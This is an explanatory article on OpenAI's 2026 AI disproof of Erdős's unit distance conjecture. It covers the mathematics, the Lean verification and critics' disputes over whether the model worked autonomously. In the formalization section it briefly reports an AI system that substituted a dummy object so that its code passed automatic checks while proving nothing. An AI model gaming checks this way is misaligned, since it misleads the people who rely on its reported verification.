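# Critics of the Hype Around OpenAI's 2026 Unit Distance Result and AI Mathematics

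## What OpenAI announced in May 2026 and what the critics disputed

The unit distance conjecture, which the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946, concerns how often the same distance can occur among a finite number of points in the plane. Most specialists believed it. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that one of its unreleased AI models had disproved the conjecture (OpenAI, 2026). The mathematicians who checked the argument found it correct, and some ranked it above anything AI had previously produced in their field.

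The next day Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, published a post urging readers to treat the news with scepticism. On 2 June, 16 researchers published the Leiden Declaration, a broader statement on AI and mathematics. These critics accepted the proof that the conjecture was false. They objected to claims by companies and newspapers that a machine had produced such results alone, that it could reason about anything, and that the public and governments should plan accordingly.

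### The problem and its bounds

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can lie exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* gives the example of nine points, which form eight such pairs when arranged in a row and 12 in a three-by-three grid. A row of n points has n − 1 pairs, while a square grid has about 2n when n is large, because nearly every point has four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

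Erdős improved on this by keeping the grid and shrinking its spacing. If neighbouring points are 1/5 of a unit apart, a point lies one unit from the points five steps along its row or column, and also from those three steps along one axis and four along the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Most points now have 12 partners instead of four, and the total rises to about 6n. A spacing of 1/√65 gives 16 partners, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². In general, Erdős's method chooses a whole number m that is a sum of two squares in as many ways as possible, then rescales the grid so that the distance √m becomes one unit. Larger grids allow better choices of m, so the number of partners per point keeps growing. Erdős showed that the total reaches n^(1+C/log log n) for some constant C.

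An exponent of exactly 1 would mean that the number of pairs grows in proportion to the number of points. Erdős's construction gives an exponent of 1 + C/log log n. The excess over 1 shrinks towards zero as n grows, but very slowly, because log log n is about 2.6 at a million points and only 5.4 at 10^100. He conjectured that no construction could do essentially better. The conjecture is usually stated as an upper bound of n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that tends to zero as n grows. He also stated a stricter version, in which the upper bound has the same form as the count from his construction.

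Mathematicians could prove only a much weaker limit. Erdős noted that two circles of radius one cross in at most two points, so at most two points can be at distance one from both points in any given pair. This limits the number of unit distances among n points to O(n^(3/2)), meaning at most a constant times n^(3/2). In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the limit to O(n^(4/3)), which has not been improved since. Before May 2026, the true exponent was known to lie between 1 and 4/3, and experts expected it to be 1. Erdős offered $300 for an answer in 1982 and later raised the prize to $500, payable for a proof or a disproof.

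OpenAI's model produced a proof that the exponent is larger than 1. For infinitely many values of n, the proof gives a set of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, where δ is a fixed positive number. The sets come from high-dimensional grids, which the proof builds with algebraic number theory and projects onto the plane. The original proof does not give a value for δ. A simplified version in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a δ of about 6 × 10^−38. The number theorist Will Sawin (2026) then sharpened every step in *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem* and reached δ = 0.014, which is still far below the 1984 upper bound of δ = 1/3.

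### Why so small an exponent refutes the conjecture

The extra 0.014 in the exponent makes little difference at ordinary scales. At a million points, n^0.014 is about 1.2, so n^1.014 is about 1.2 million pairs. That is fewer than the square grid already gives, and Sawin's theorem also divides this figure by an unspecified constant. At 10^100 points, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, n^0.014 is about 25.

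Erdős's construction stays ahead of the new one up to even larger values of n. If its constant C were 1, the new exponent would exceed the old one only when 1/log log n fell below 0.014, at which point n would have more than 10^30 digits. Mehtaab Sawhney, one of the OpenAI researchers involved, told Scientific American that the sets the AI used to beat this 80-year-old record are too difficult to draw even for a small number of points.

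The size of δ doesn't matter for the conjecture, however, because the conjecture was about the limit. It implied that for any fixed δ above 0, be it a tenth or 10^−38, no arrangement could reach the exponent 1 + δ once n was large enough. Reaching that exponent for infinitely many n, with the same δ, is therefore enough to disprove it, even if some values of n are exceptions. This also disproves Erdős's stricter version, because C/log log n eventually drops below any fixed δ.

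The result matters because it bears on a belief that specialists had held for 80 years, and because of how it was produced. It has no direct use, which is normal in pure mathematics. Any claim that it matters outside the field therefore has to depend on the model's abilities, which is what the critics focused on.

### The wording of the announcement

OpenAI says the proof marks "the first time that a prominent open problem" at the centre of a mathematical field "has been solved autonomously by AI". It credits "a new general-purpose reasoning model" and says the capabilities on display "matter beyond mathematics". It names biology, physics, materials science, engineering and medicine, and adds that AI will soon take a serious part in the creative side of research, including research on AI itself.

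A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out long intermediate working before it answers. That working is called its chain of thought, and OpenAI published an abridged version of the one behind this proof. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while working on a problem, as distinct from the computation used to train it. More test-time compute generally means a longer chain of thought or more attempts. After checking the first proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem at different levels of test-time compute.

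OpenAI said in its announcement that the new model had no training specific to mathematics, no special preparation for the unit distance problem and no scaffolding for searching through proof strategies. Scaffolding is software around a model that directs its search, stores its results or calls other tools, and many earlier systems for AI mathematics relied on it heavily. OpenAI was running the model on a collection of Erdős's problems that included this one.

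The same text also says, more modestly, that people still choose which problems matter and interpret the results, and that the outside mathematicians' commentary gives a much richer picture than the AI's solution alone. A fair reading has to include these statements, but they come near the end of the page, so a reader who stops after the opening paragraphs sees "autonomously" and "general-purpose" without them.

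### How the proof was checked

Lijie Chen ran the model at OpenAI, and Mark Sellke and Sawhney verified its output. They then consulted outside mathematicians, nine of whom wrote the companion paper. The paper gives a complete proof in a few pages, simpler than the model's and somewhat more general, so accepting the theorem does not require trusting the AI's text. Each author's reflections follow the proof. OpenAI asked for the commentary, but according to Scientific American, the mathematicians wrote it without the company's direct involvement.

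Five of the nine matter most for the later dispute:

- Noga Alon, a combinatorialist at Princeton, heard Erdős lecture on the problem and called the solution "an outstanding achievement".
- Thomas Bloom runs the website erdosproblems.com, which grew out of a list that he began for his own use in early 2023, as Quanta Magazine (2026) recounts. He had put the problem on a list of Erdős's ten best a month before the announcement, partly to show that not all of them were easy pickings for AI.
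- Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who also leads a research group on automatic theorem proving, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation".
- Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto checked the number theory at OpenAI's request. He said it was the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself.
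- Arul Shankar, a number theorist, went furthest: he credited current models with "original ingenious ideas".

Gowers said he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the argument in detail, and commented only on what it implied about AI. Litt had that background and wrote that he soon became convinced.

Computers then checked the proof as well. Lean is a programming language and proof checker that accepts a proof written as code only if every step follows from the ones before. Its users maintain a shared library of checked mathematics called Mathlib. Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Library*, used AI agents to translate OpenAI's proof into 14,831 lines of Lean. Their version assumes, without proving them, two earlier theorems that OpenAI's paper cites and Mathlib lacked. The first, by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich, is roughly that a finite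 group of a certain type must satisfy many relations compared with the number of elements needed to generate it. The second, by Shafarevich alone, limits the number of relations in the groups that the proof uses. Together, they show that some of these groups are infinite, which provides the infinite sequence of number systems used to construct the point sets.

An earlier formalization, which Logical Intelligence announced in *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026), ran to 33,087 lines and assumed the same two theorems. Nobody doubts either theorem, but they can be copied wrongly, and Lean cannot check whether an assumption matches the textbook. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, found errors in the first version of the company's assumptions, and its system had to correct them. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a worse case, in which an AI system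 that lacked the necessary number theory used a dummy object in its place. The resulting code passed the automatic checks while proving nothing real. This is a good reason to ask exactly what a computer has verified, although that attempt never reached the final theorem.

On 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a Lean proof that removed the remaining assumptions and relied only on the axioms of mathematics. Buzzard (2026) reports in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that OpenAI's model Sol had written 1.2 million lines of code in three weeks, while the whole of Mathlib has 2.3 million lines and took nine years. Buzzard ran the code and found that it did prove hard theorems of number theory. Nobody is going to read all of it, but a person needs to read only the final statement, which takes a few lines in Morrison's version in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*: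 there is a δ > 0 such that, for arbitrarily large n, some set of n points has at least n^(1+δ) unit distances.

### Disputing a result and disputing its framing

Critics could dispute the result itself or its framing, the announcement's account of what it means. Disputing the result would require finding a gap in the proof, and there is no serious prospect of that after the companion paper and Alexeev's code. But even a perfect proof doesn't show how much help its author had or how many other problems the same author failed to solve, and it isn't evidence for claims about medicine. Lean would accept the same code from a model working alone, a model with help or a human mathematician.

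Disputes over framing can also be about facts. Whether the model worked "autonomously" depends on what people did between posing the question and publishing the answer, and whether it is "general-purpose" depends on how it was trained and how it performs on other tasks. OpenAI holds most of the evidence on both. The word "hype" is useful only for claims about significance or ability that go beyond the evidence given for them, even if those claims later turn out to be correct.

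OpenAI's announcement quotes Bloom's "moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof teaches mathematicians something new, and his hopeful closing paragraph. Between those two passages in the companion paper, Bloom wrote that some people in the area might be disappointed "with how little this tells us", and that human researchers had significantly improved the AI's proof. The announcement omits both remarks. Its quotations are accurate, but the selection makes the result look somewhat larger than it does in Bloom's full text.

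Marcus was the first critic to reach a wide audience, with *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* on 21 May. He called the result "clearly impressive" but objected that OpenAI had not said how it trained the model, what the model cost to run, how it performed on other tests or how many attempts had failed. He argued that without this information, nobody could say what the result meant outside mathematics.

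Most of the post consists of an email from Cal Newport, a Georgetown computer scientist who also writes about technology for general readers. Newport called AI's role in mathematics "genuinely important and exciting". He accepted OpenAI's statement about scaffolding, and thought the real technical news was that a chain of thought could do this work without it. But he rejected the picture of the model as a standalone mathematician and credited people with a larger share of the work than OpenAI had in its announcement. He also warned against generalizing from mathematics and coding, two fields that happen to suit language models. Marcus also pointed to the statistician Kareem Carr, who had offered a more restrained interpretation of Gowers's remarks than the one in circulation.

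The Leiden Declaration, by contrast, is a statement by researchers about the future of mathematics, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, the field's world body. News reports presented it as more than 150 mathematicians telling governments not to believe the hype.

These people do not divide cleanly into believers and doubters. Gowers and Litt, whose praise OpenAI could quote, both described the solution as the work of an AI without human help, so on that point they agree with the company and disagree with Newport. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, who also co-wrote the companion paper, came closer to Marcus. She found the argument beautiful but warned that one success does not show how often AI systems have offered false proofs.

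## Did the model solve the problem on its own?

Gowers described the unit distance problem as the first famous open problem that AI had solved without human intervention "once it had been trained and then given the problem to solve". People also decided that the model's answer deserved attention. Whether it is fair to say the model did the rest "autonomously" depends on what else people did. Two earlier episodes had given critics reasons to ask about this.

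### Two earlier claims

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, but the model had found the solutions in published papers. Bloom replied that "open" on his website meant only that he personally knew of no paper with a solution. He called the claim a "dramatic misrepresentation", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*.

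Weil's claim would have been wrong even if GPT-5 had searched the literature with no human help. Critics learned from the episode to ask whether a model has produced a solution or found an existing one. For the unit distance problem, the model clearly produced one. Nobody has found an earlier disproof, and Bloom himself co-wrote the paper that explains the new one. The model built on published number theory, some of it uncited, but specialists know of no one who had used it to settle this question.

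First Proof, a test that a group of mathematicians set in February 2026, was designed to avoid this confusion. They posted ten questions from their own research and withheld the answers. But some entries, including OpenAI's, had human help. OpenAI's staff asked their model to expand some of its proofs after experts had commented on them, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts. This help fell far short of doing the mathematics for the model, but an expert's request for more detail shows where a proof is weak, and whoever picks the best attempt does part of the checking. After First Proof, critics had reason to ask for a list of every human contribution, including the choice of which answer to publish.

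### Who did what

"Solved" covers at least seven stages of work. A model is autonomous at a given stage if nobody supplies it with ideas or makes decisions for it there. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI and the mathematicians involved give this account:

| Stage | Who did it | Missing from the May publications |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | OpenAI's researchers | The full list of problems they tried |
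| Wording the prompt | An AI system | The instructions given to that system, and any other prompts |
| Searching for an approach | The model | The unedited working |
| Finding the construction | The model | The unedited working |
| Writing the proof | The model; people then rewrote it with AI help | The intermediate drafts |
| Checking the proof | An AI grading system, then mathematicians, then Lean | Details of the grading system |
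| Explaining the proof | Mathematicians, with a little AI help | |

Nobody disputes that people chose the problem, as one of a larger collection. Litt observed in the companion paper that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from models working through a whole list of problems and solving some of them. He wrote that a human mathematician instead picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply.

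OpenAI's claim of autonomy also doesn't cover the model's training. The company put its own name on the proof and listed no human authors. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch suggested in *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026) that Chen, Sellke and Sawhney should perhaps have been the authors. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, objected in the comments under Gasarch's post that a great deal goes into creating such a model, and that it would be inappropriate to single out the people "at the end of the funnel". That is a reasonable defence of the byline, but his point also applies to the question of autonomy, since much human work comes before the stage at which the model counts as autonomous.

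### The prompt

OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, the paper that contains the proof, provides the best evidence about the middle stages. It includes a statement on the use of AI, the full prompt and the model's final response. In the paper, OpenAI says that the problem "was solved in a completely automated fashion" and that an AI system wrote the prompt.

The prompt defines the problem and requires a complete solution. The model had to prove or disprove Erdős's bound. The wording favours neither outcome and does not mention number theory. The last paragraph rules out partial progress, so even an improvement on the 1984 upper bound, which OpenAI says would be a major advance, would not have counted. That paragraph would suit almost any open problem and was presumably meant to keep the model from settling for something easier.

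The model proved more than the prompt required. The question concerned only Erdős's stricter conjecture, and a construction whose exponent fell towards 1 more slowly than in Erdős's own construction would have refuted it. The model's construction also disproves the weaker, better-known form of the conjecture.

Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing at Leiden University who co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, complained to The New York Times that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its methods, "human-written prompts", training data or computing resources. Smithsonian magazine repeats the complaint without correcting it. He has a point about training data and computing resources, but he is wrong about prompts, unless he meant the instructions that someone gave to the AI system that wrote the prompt OpenAI disclosed.

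OpenAI may also have tried other prompts first. One anonymous commenter under Gasarch's post was certain that the company had used several and had adjusted the system after each failure. Another replied that "completely automated" suggested otherwise, but added that OpenAI had surely tried the model on other problems too. Neither offered evidence. Rewording the question until the model found the right approach would have been a form of guidance, but running the same prompt many times would not, though it would have made the result more expensive.

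### From the model's answer to the published proofs

According to Scientific American, the model produced hundreds of pages of working and then a final response. OpenAI's automated grading system rated the response very likely correct, and the company says its researchers began to examine it carefully only after that. OpenAI reproduces the response as it was before any grading or rewriting. It is a complete proof that fills less than three pages.

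The proof relies on number fields, which are number systems that extend the ordinary fractions by including roots of a polynomial. A field's degree measures how far it extends them. Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers, and these belong to a field of degree 2. The model used an infinite sequence of fields whose degrees, written 2f, grow without limit. It chose them so that the same t primes split into as many factors as possible in every field.

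In a field of degree 2f, those primes give tf pairs of mirror-image factors. Taking one factor from each pair gives 2^(tf) combinations. These fall into at most H^f classes, where H is a constant, so some class must contain at least (2^t/H)^f combinations. From that class, the model obtained an equal number of different steps of length one. It then took a finite piece of a grid in 2f dimensions and projected it onto the plane. On average, each point has at least the square root of (2^t/H)^f partners at distance one. The number of points is at most e^(Bf), where B is another constant. If 2^t is larger than H, both bounds grow exponentially with f, so the number of partners per point is at least a fixed power of the number of points, which the conjecture rules out.

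OpenAI's edited version takes the same approach as the model's original proof and reaches the same formula for δ. People added references, reorganized the arguments and explained steps that the model had left to specialists. The companion paper changes more. The model's proof needed many primes and had to balance their number against the size of H. After reading it, Sawin saw that high powers of a single prime would be enough, and the companion paper uses the prime 101. Alon and colleagues call the model's version "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect.

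They also simplified the sequence of fields. The model built it from extensions whose degrees are powers of 3, while the companion paper uses powers of 2, a change that Sawin credits to Victor Wang, another of the nine authors. The reason given in the model's final response was to avoid certain complications at the prime 2, and a line in its chain of thought mentions similar "nuisances". The mathematicians found that powers of 2 were a bit simpler. This is a small piece of evidence that the answer came from the model's own working, since the same unnecessary choice appears in both the chain of thought and the final response, and the experts removed it afterwards.

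Checking involved both people and machines throughout. AI agents wrote the code for the formalization by Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, but the researchers compared its two assumed theorems with the literature by hand. Explaining the result was mostly human work. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, published his own account of the constructions, *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), in July. AI also played a minor part in the explanation. The companion paper thanks ChatGPT for finding a convenient reference.

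### Newport's account of the extraction

In the email that Marcus published, Newport wrote that the model had helped "identify" a counterexample. According to him, professional mathematicians then found it within a long transcript of the model's reasoning, extracted the key parts and rewrote them as a shorter proof.

This is inaccurate on the most important point. The model gave the counterexample in its final response, along with a proof that it works, so nobody had to extract it from a transcript. OpenAI's edited version of the proof is about three times as long as the model's, even without the appendix. Bloom wrote in the companion paper that the AI's original proof was "completely valid", which suggests that mathematicians did not assemble it from fragments.

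Newport was right that people rewrote the proof. According to a footnote in the companion paper, the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. The outside mathematicians received a draft that had already gone through some rewriting. Scientific American reported that they had seen only an edited version of the model's train of thought, which contradicts Newport's statement that Bloom had reviewed the full output. Smithsonian magazine reported that OpenAI had not released the original output at all. That is true of the model's working, but OpenAI's paper includes the final response.

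Newport also compared the model to the design software that let architects create more daring buildings. He argued that the software made architects more capable without being a better architect than they were. But an architect who uses such software already has a building in mind, whereas no mathematician had the construction in mind before the model produced it. Experts then checked it and tidied it up. The analogy works better for Newport's wider point that AI is not a standalone mathematician, since people still chose the question and worked out what the answer meant.

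Gasarch noted that Marcus regarded the proof as AI-assisted, while OpenAI and the companion paper presented it as AI-generated. He thought there might be a continuum between the two, but sided with "AI-generated" because he trusted Alon and his co-authors. They are highly qualified to judge whether the proof is correct, but they know less about how it was produced because they became involved afterwards. Gowers heard about it from Bubeck on a video call, and Litt became involved when Sellke and Sawhney asked him to check the argument. Their statements that no human helped must therefore rest largely on what OpenAI told them. OpenAI's word is also the only evidence that the printed response is the original one, although no known evidence contradicts it.

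### Did anyone at OpenAI steer the model?

The most specific suspicion concerns Boris Alexeev, the OpenAI researcher who announced the complete Lean proof in June. Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician and one of the companion paper's nine authors, wrote in the paper that he had once tried and failed to find a counterexample using an approach Alexeev suggested. An online commenter concluded that someone at OpenAI already had the key insight and that the staff could have guided the model towards it. The commenter added that Alexeev had co-written an earlier paper on unit distances in small sets of points.

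The commenter misread the passage. Alexeev had suggested a varying family of number fields of bounded degree, but the model's proof depends on degrees that grow without limit. Tsimerman says he did think of increasing the degree, but that it is "a very scary dynamic" and often doesn't work out.

The difference matters. Sawin explains in the companion paper that the most natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to pick one field and take larger and larger sets of points from it. This gives Erdős's old bound whichever field one picks, so a mathematician who tried it would see no sign that a sequence of fields could do better. The model instead kept the size of its window fixed and let the degree of the field grow. A hint about number fields would still have helped it somewhat, but Tsimerman made no progress with the hint that Alexeev is known to have given.

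The commenter's conclusion requires that Alexeev, or someone who knew his idea, took part in the run. The published accounts instead name Chen, Sellke and Sawhney, along with Alexander Wei and Hongxun Wu, who told the story with Chen on the OpenAI Podcast's *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem*. Because the prompt contains no hints, someone would also have had to intervene while the model was working and pass on an idea that Alexeev is not known to have had. OpenAI's statement that the process was completely automated would then be false.

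The commenter had a subtler method in mind, in which someone watches the model work and restarts it from an earlier point whenever it takes a wrong turn. The commenter is right that the resulting text would look just like that of an unaided run, so no one could rule this out by reading the transcript. But the person watching would have to recognize a wrong turn, and an expert might well have stopped the model just as it started on the path that succeeded. Someone with no opinion about the mathematics could still restart the model whenever it got stuck, but that would amount to making more attempts without mathematical guidance.

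OpenAI's abridged chain of thought suggests another origin for the idea. In a passage that Alon and colleagues quote, the model writes that the best arrangements of points can always be described with algebraic numbers, though possibly of enormous degree. It adds that the high degree might be more than a nuisance and could supply counterexamples. Shankar, who also read the chain of thought, wrote that the model went quickly through a vast number of ideas until it reached the crucial one, then worked methodically towards the proof. This doesn't read like a response to a hint, but it is only modest evidence because OpenAI edited the text before anyone outside the company saw it.

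A stronger test is whether AI can find the same idea without OpenAI's staff involved. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) gave the problem to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had released in February, before the proof existed. The model ran without internet access in a system of many cooperating agents, which carried partial results, objections and failed attempts from one round to the next. After 15 rounds, the system had produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's proof, aimed at an explicit exponent above 1.

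A publicly available model could get to the main idea, so there is less need to explain OpenAI's result by steering. This doesn't prove that OpenAI's run was unaided, because the researchers who tested that model already knew the conjecture was false when they chose the problem, and their system supplied the kind of scaffolding that OpenAI says it didn't use. Only OpenAI can settle the matter, by publishing the unedited working and a log of every restart and every message the model received.

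## Was it insight or patient search?

If nobody steered the model, then it found the construction itself. Newport still thought that this was a smaller achievement than it looked. His argument, in the email that Marcus published, draws on Bloom's explanation of why the problem had stayed open for so long. It has three premises and a conclusion:

- Specialists believed the conjecture, so few of them looked hard for a counterexample.
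- The tools for building one already existed in algebraic number theory.
- The model knew those tools and had the patience to keep applying them to an unpromising idea.
- The result therefore doesn't mean that such models are "smarter" than human mathematicians.

The premises are mostly right. The conclusion depends on whether patience and knowledge alone were enough, which is hard to judge without knowing roughly what the model had to find.

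### Why specialists had missed it

Bloom thinks most of the human effort on the problem went into proving the conjecture, and the mathematicians who wrote with him agree that nearly everyone believed it. Mathematicians had better grounds for believing it than Erdős's authority. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* cites a 2023 theorem by Noga Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann, who proved that the conjecture holds for almost every formula that could define distance in the plane, though ordinary distance turned out to be an exception.

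Gowers gave another reason why the unit distance conjecture looked likely to be true. It implies a related conjecture about how many different distances n points must have, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz had proved almost completely. Gowers had thought a little about the problem himself, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture.

Bloom listed four things that a good mathematician would have had to do to find the counterexample:

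1. Spend a lot of time on the problem.
2. Try seriously to disprove the conjecture.
3. Believe that extending Erdős's grid to other number fields was worth a long effort.
4. Know enough class field theory, a branch of algebraic number theory, to see that existing theorems could finish the job.

Few people meet even two of these conditions. Bloom wrote that the AI met all four, and he credited its "superhuman levels of patience" and wide technical knowledge. OpenAI met the first condition for the model by giving it the problem, but the prompt contained no hints, so the model met the other three itself.

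Melanie Matchett Wood took this reasoning further. She believes that if the companion paper's authors had been assembled a month earlier and asked for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the AI's solution. She added that nobody had any reason to assemble them. Her claim is plausible, but in her scenario the experts are given two ideas the model had to work out for itself, that the conjecture was false and that number theory was the place to look. Tsimerman had both ideas and the right background but failed, although he worked on the problem only briefly. Alon said the AI did what "lots of excellent human researchers tried and failed to do".

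### From Gaussian integers to towers of fields

Erdős's grid is built from the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. The squared distance of a + bi from the origin is a² + b², which factors as (a + bi)(a − bi), so a question about distances becomes a question about factors.

Some ordinary primes factor in the Gaussian integers, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a point at squared distance 65 from the origin. The four possible products are 4 + 7i, 8 − i and their mirror images. Quarter turns about the origin bring the total to 16 points, which correspond to the 16 partners that each point has in a grid with a spacing of 1/√65.

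Including the prime 17 doubles the number of partners to 32. Each further prime doubles it again if it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, since only those primes split in this way. The first six are 5, 13, 17, 29, 37 and 41. With all six, a point has 256 partners, but the squared distance is almost 49 million and the grid needs at least on the order of that many points. The last doubling made the grid 41 times larger, and the next would make it 53 times larger. Because the grid must grow by a larger factor for each doubling, the exponent in Erdős's construction falls back towards 1.

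In the new proof, the same prime splits into more mirror-image pairs of factors as the degree 2f of the field grows. Each extra pair doubles the number of combinations without requiring a larger prime.

Two problems could cancel this gain. Factorization in larger fields often isn't unique, and many combinations of factors then fail to correspond to an actual number in the field. The field's grid, which now has 2f dimensions, may also be so sparse that few of its points fall inside the region the proof uses. The field's discriminant limits how severe both problems can be. For the proof to work, the discriminant must grow by no more than a constant factor for each extra degree.

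Most familiar sequences of fields fail this requirement. For a prime p, the field generated by the p-th roots of 1 has degree p − 1 and a discriminant of size p^(p−2). The factor per degree is therefore close to p, so it grows without limit as p increases.

Class field towers meet the requirement. A tower is a sequence of fields, each containing the one before, in which only primes from a fixed list may ramify (acquire repeated factors). This restriction keeps the discriminant small enough. The tower might stop after a few steps, but the theorem of Golod and Shafarevich can rule that out. It implies that the tower's symmetry group is infinite if the number of relations is at most a quarter of the square of the number of generators.

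Alon and colleagues give an example in which only the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 may ramify and 101 must split completely in every field. The group has five generators and at most six relations, just under the limit of 5²/4 = 6.25, so the tower is infinite. Adding i to each of its fields gives the fields the proof needs.

### The step that was new

Number theorists had already used these towers to construct error-correcting codes and dense sphere packings, and had published towers in which infinitely many primes split completely. Alon and colleagues say one new ingredient was letting the degree of the field grow without limit in this problem.

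That step looks less natural here than it does for codes and packings, which are about high dimensions from the start, because the unit distance problem is about the plane. Projecting an entire high-dimensional grid of this kind onto the plane brings its points arbitrarily close together, so the result is no longer a grid. The proof has to cut out a finite piece first.

Specialists also had little to encourage them, since any single field gives only Erdős's old bound. Small examples would have misled them. Understanding AI shows an arrangement of 1,345 points, built in a similar way to the new one, that has 5,916 unit distances, while a square grid of only 1,296 points has 7,632.

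Someone who pressed on anyway would have had to make several linked decisions. Tsimerman lists some of them, including how large the primes should be, how large a region to use, and how much splitting to require, since more splitting makes the fields harder to build. He called the construction intimidating "even if you know what is going on", and warned that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

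### How much of a hint would an expert have needed?

Gowers at first thought that the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent an evening "adjusting my world view". When he learned the next morning that it was a disproof, he felt "a big relief". He had expected a proof to need a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things until it got lucky. He said he didn't know whether this had happened. OpenAI's later tests make pure luck unlikely, since, according to Understanding AI, the model solved the problem about half the time when it had the largest computing budget.

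To make the comparison more precise, Gowers described a measure his research group had discussed, which he calls "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". Under this measure, the difficulty of a proof is roughly the length of the shortest hint that would let an expert reconstruct it. Suppose the hint is k bits long and the expert then needs time t. An expert without the hint could try all 2^k strings of k bits, so Gowers suggests measuring difficulty by something like 2^k + t.

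The first hint for the unit distance problem is to look for a counterexample. This hint can be stated in one bit, but Gowers argues that it should count for more because it would have surprised the experts. For example, an expert who put the chance of a counterexample at 1 in 32 would gain five bits of information from it. A further hint is to return to Erdős's grid, where the Gaussian integers could lead the expert to consider other number fields. Sawin proposed the last hint, which is to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. He thought it would help a great deal, though probably not enough to turn the rest of the proof into an exercise.

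Gowers concluded that the whole sequence was fairly short, and guessed that Guth and Katz's proof would have needed a much longer one. An experiment soon after the announcement supports him. Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, found that GPT-5.5, a model already on sale, could also disprove the conjecture with a small hint.

Marcus cited Kareem Carr's "tempered view" of Gowers's remarks as support for Newport. Gowers's relief fits that reading, and so does his suggestion that AI may have an advantage only in "certain styles of problem". But he also bet that progress would continue, and that AI would soon solve many problems whose solutions would be "hard to explain away as easier than expected with hindsight".

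By his measure, each extra bit of hint doubles the search, so a model patient enough to make a thousand times as many attempts as a person can make up for only about ten bits. To find a proof that needs a long hint, it must also be good at choosing what to try. Gowers wrote that his relief would stay justified only if AI were much less efficient than people at choosing, and he saw no obvious sign of such inefficiency in the model's chain of thought.

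### Whether patience excludes originality

Arul Shankar reached the opposite conclusion to Newport from much the same facts. He noticed that most of the chain of thought was devoted to building a counterexample, and took this to show some mixture of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a tendency to attempt constructions. That tendency would be a bias rather than an insight, because a model that always looks for counterexamples will seem perceptive whenever a conjecture is false. But the bias would not explain how the model recognized the crucial idea among the many it tried.

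Shankar also identified two changes the proof makes to Erdős's approach. First, Erdős fixed the field and used more and more primes, whereas the model fixed the primes and varied the field. Shankar said number theorists in some areas often make this switch. Second, the model took its fields from a tower of increasing degree, which is much rarer in a problem with a fixed number of dimensions. Shankar called the proof very "human" but extremely ingenious.

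Daniel Litt called the argument "quite clever and natural" and placed the problem among the few well-known ones solved by a short, clever argument. His other examples are the finite field Kakeya conjecture, proved by Zeev Dvir, and the sensitivity conjecture, proved by Hao Huang. Both mathematicians are still credited with insight, though their proofs were short. Litt suggested an uncomfortable explanation for such cases, that mathematicians specialize too narrowly and settle too early on one belief about the answer.

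Newport drew a comparison with architects' design software, using Frank Gehry's Stata Center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as his example. The comparison would fit if a mathematician had thought of using fields of growing degree and asked a model to work out the details. Here, the model made the design decisions to look for a counterexample, use number theory and let the degree grow.

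Newport is right that one proof cannot show that a model is smarter than mathematicians in general. But if he means that the model was patient rather than original, he is wrong, because a long search succeeds only when the searcher can tell which idea to pursue. Mathematicians also search, but they usually leave their failed attempts out of their papers.

### Counterexamples and proofs by August

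A single result could not show whether AI was good at mathematics in general or mainly at finding neglected counterexamples, but by August 2026 there were more cases. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which states that a function built from polynomials can be reversed if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a counterexample short enough to fit in a single social media post. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains that his function in three dimensions has a constant determinant of −2 but sends several inputs to the same output. The conjecture is therefore false in every dimension above two, while the two-dimensional case remains open.

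*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), published on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, sorts such results into two groups. Some are counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, such as the Jacobian conjecture. Others apply known techniques to problems where experts had not thought of using them. The article puts the unit distance result in the second group, even though it is also a counterexample, because the hard part was connecting two fields of mathematics.

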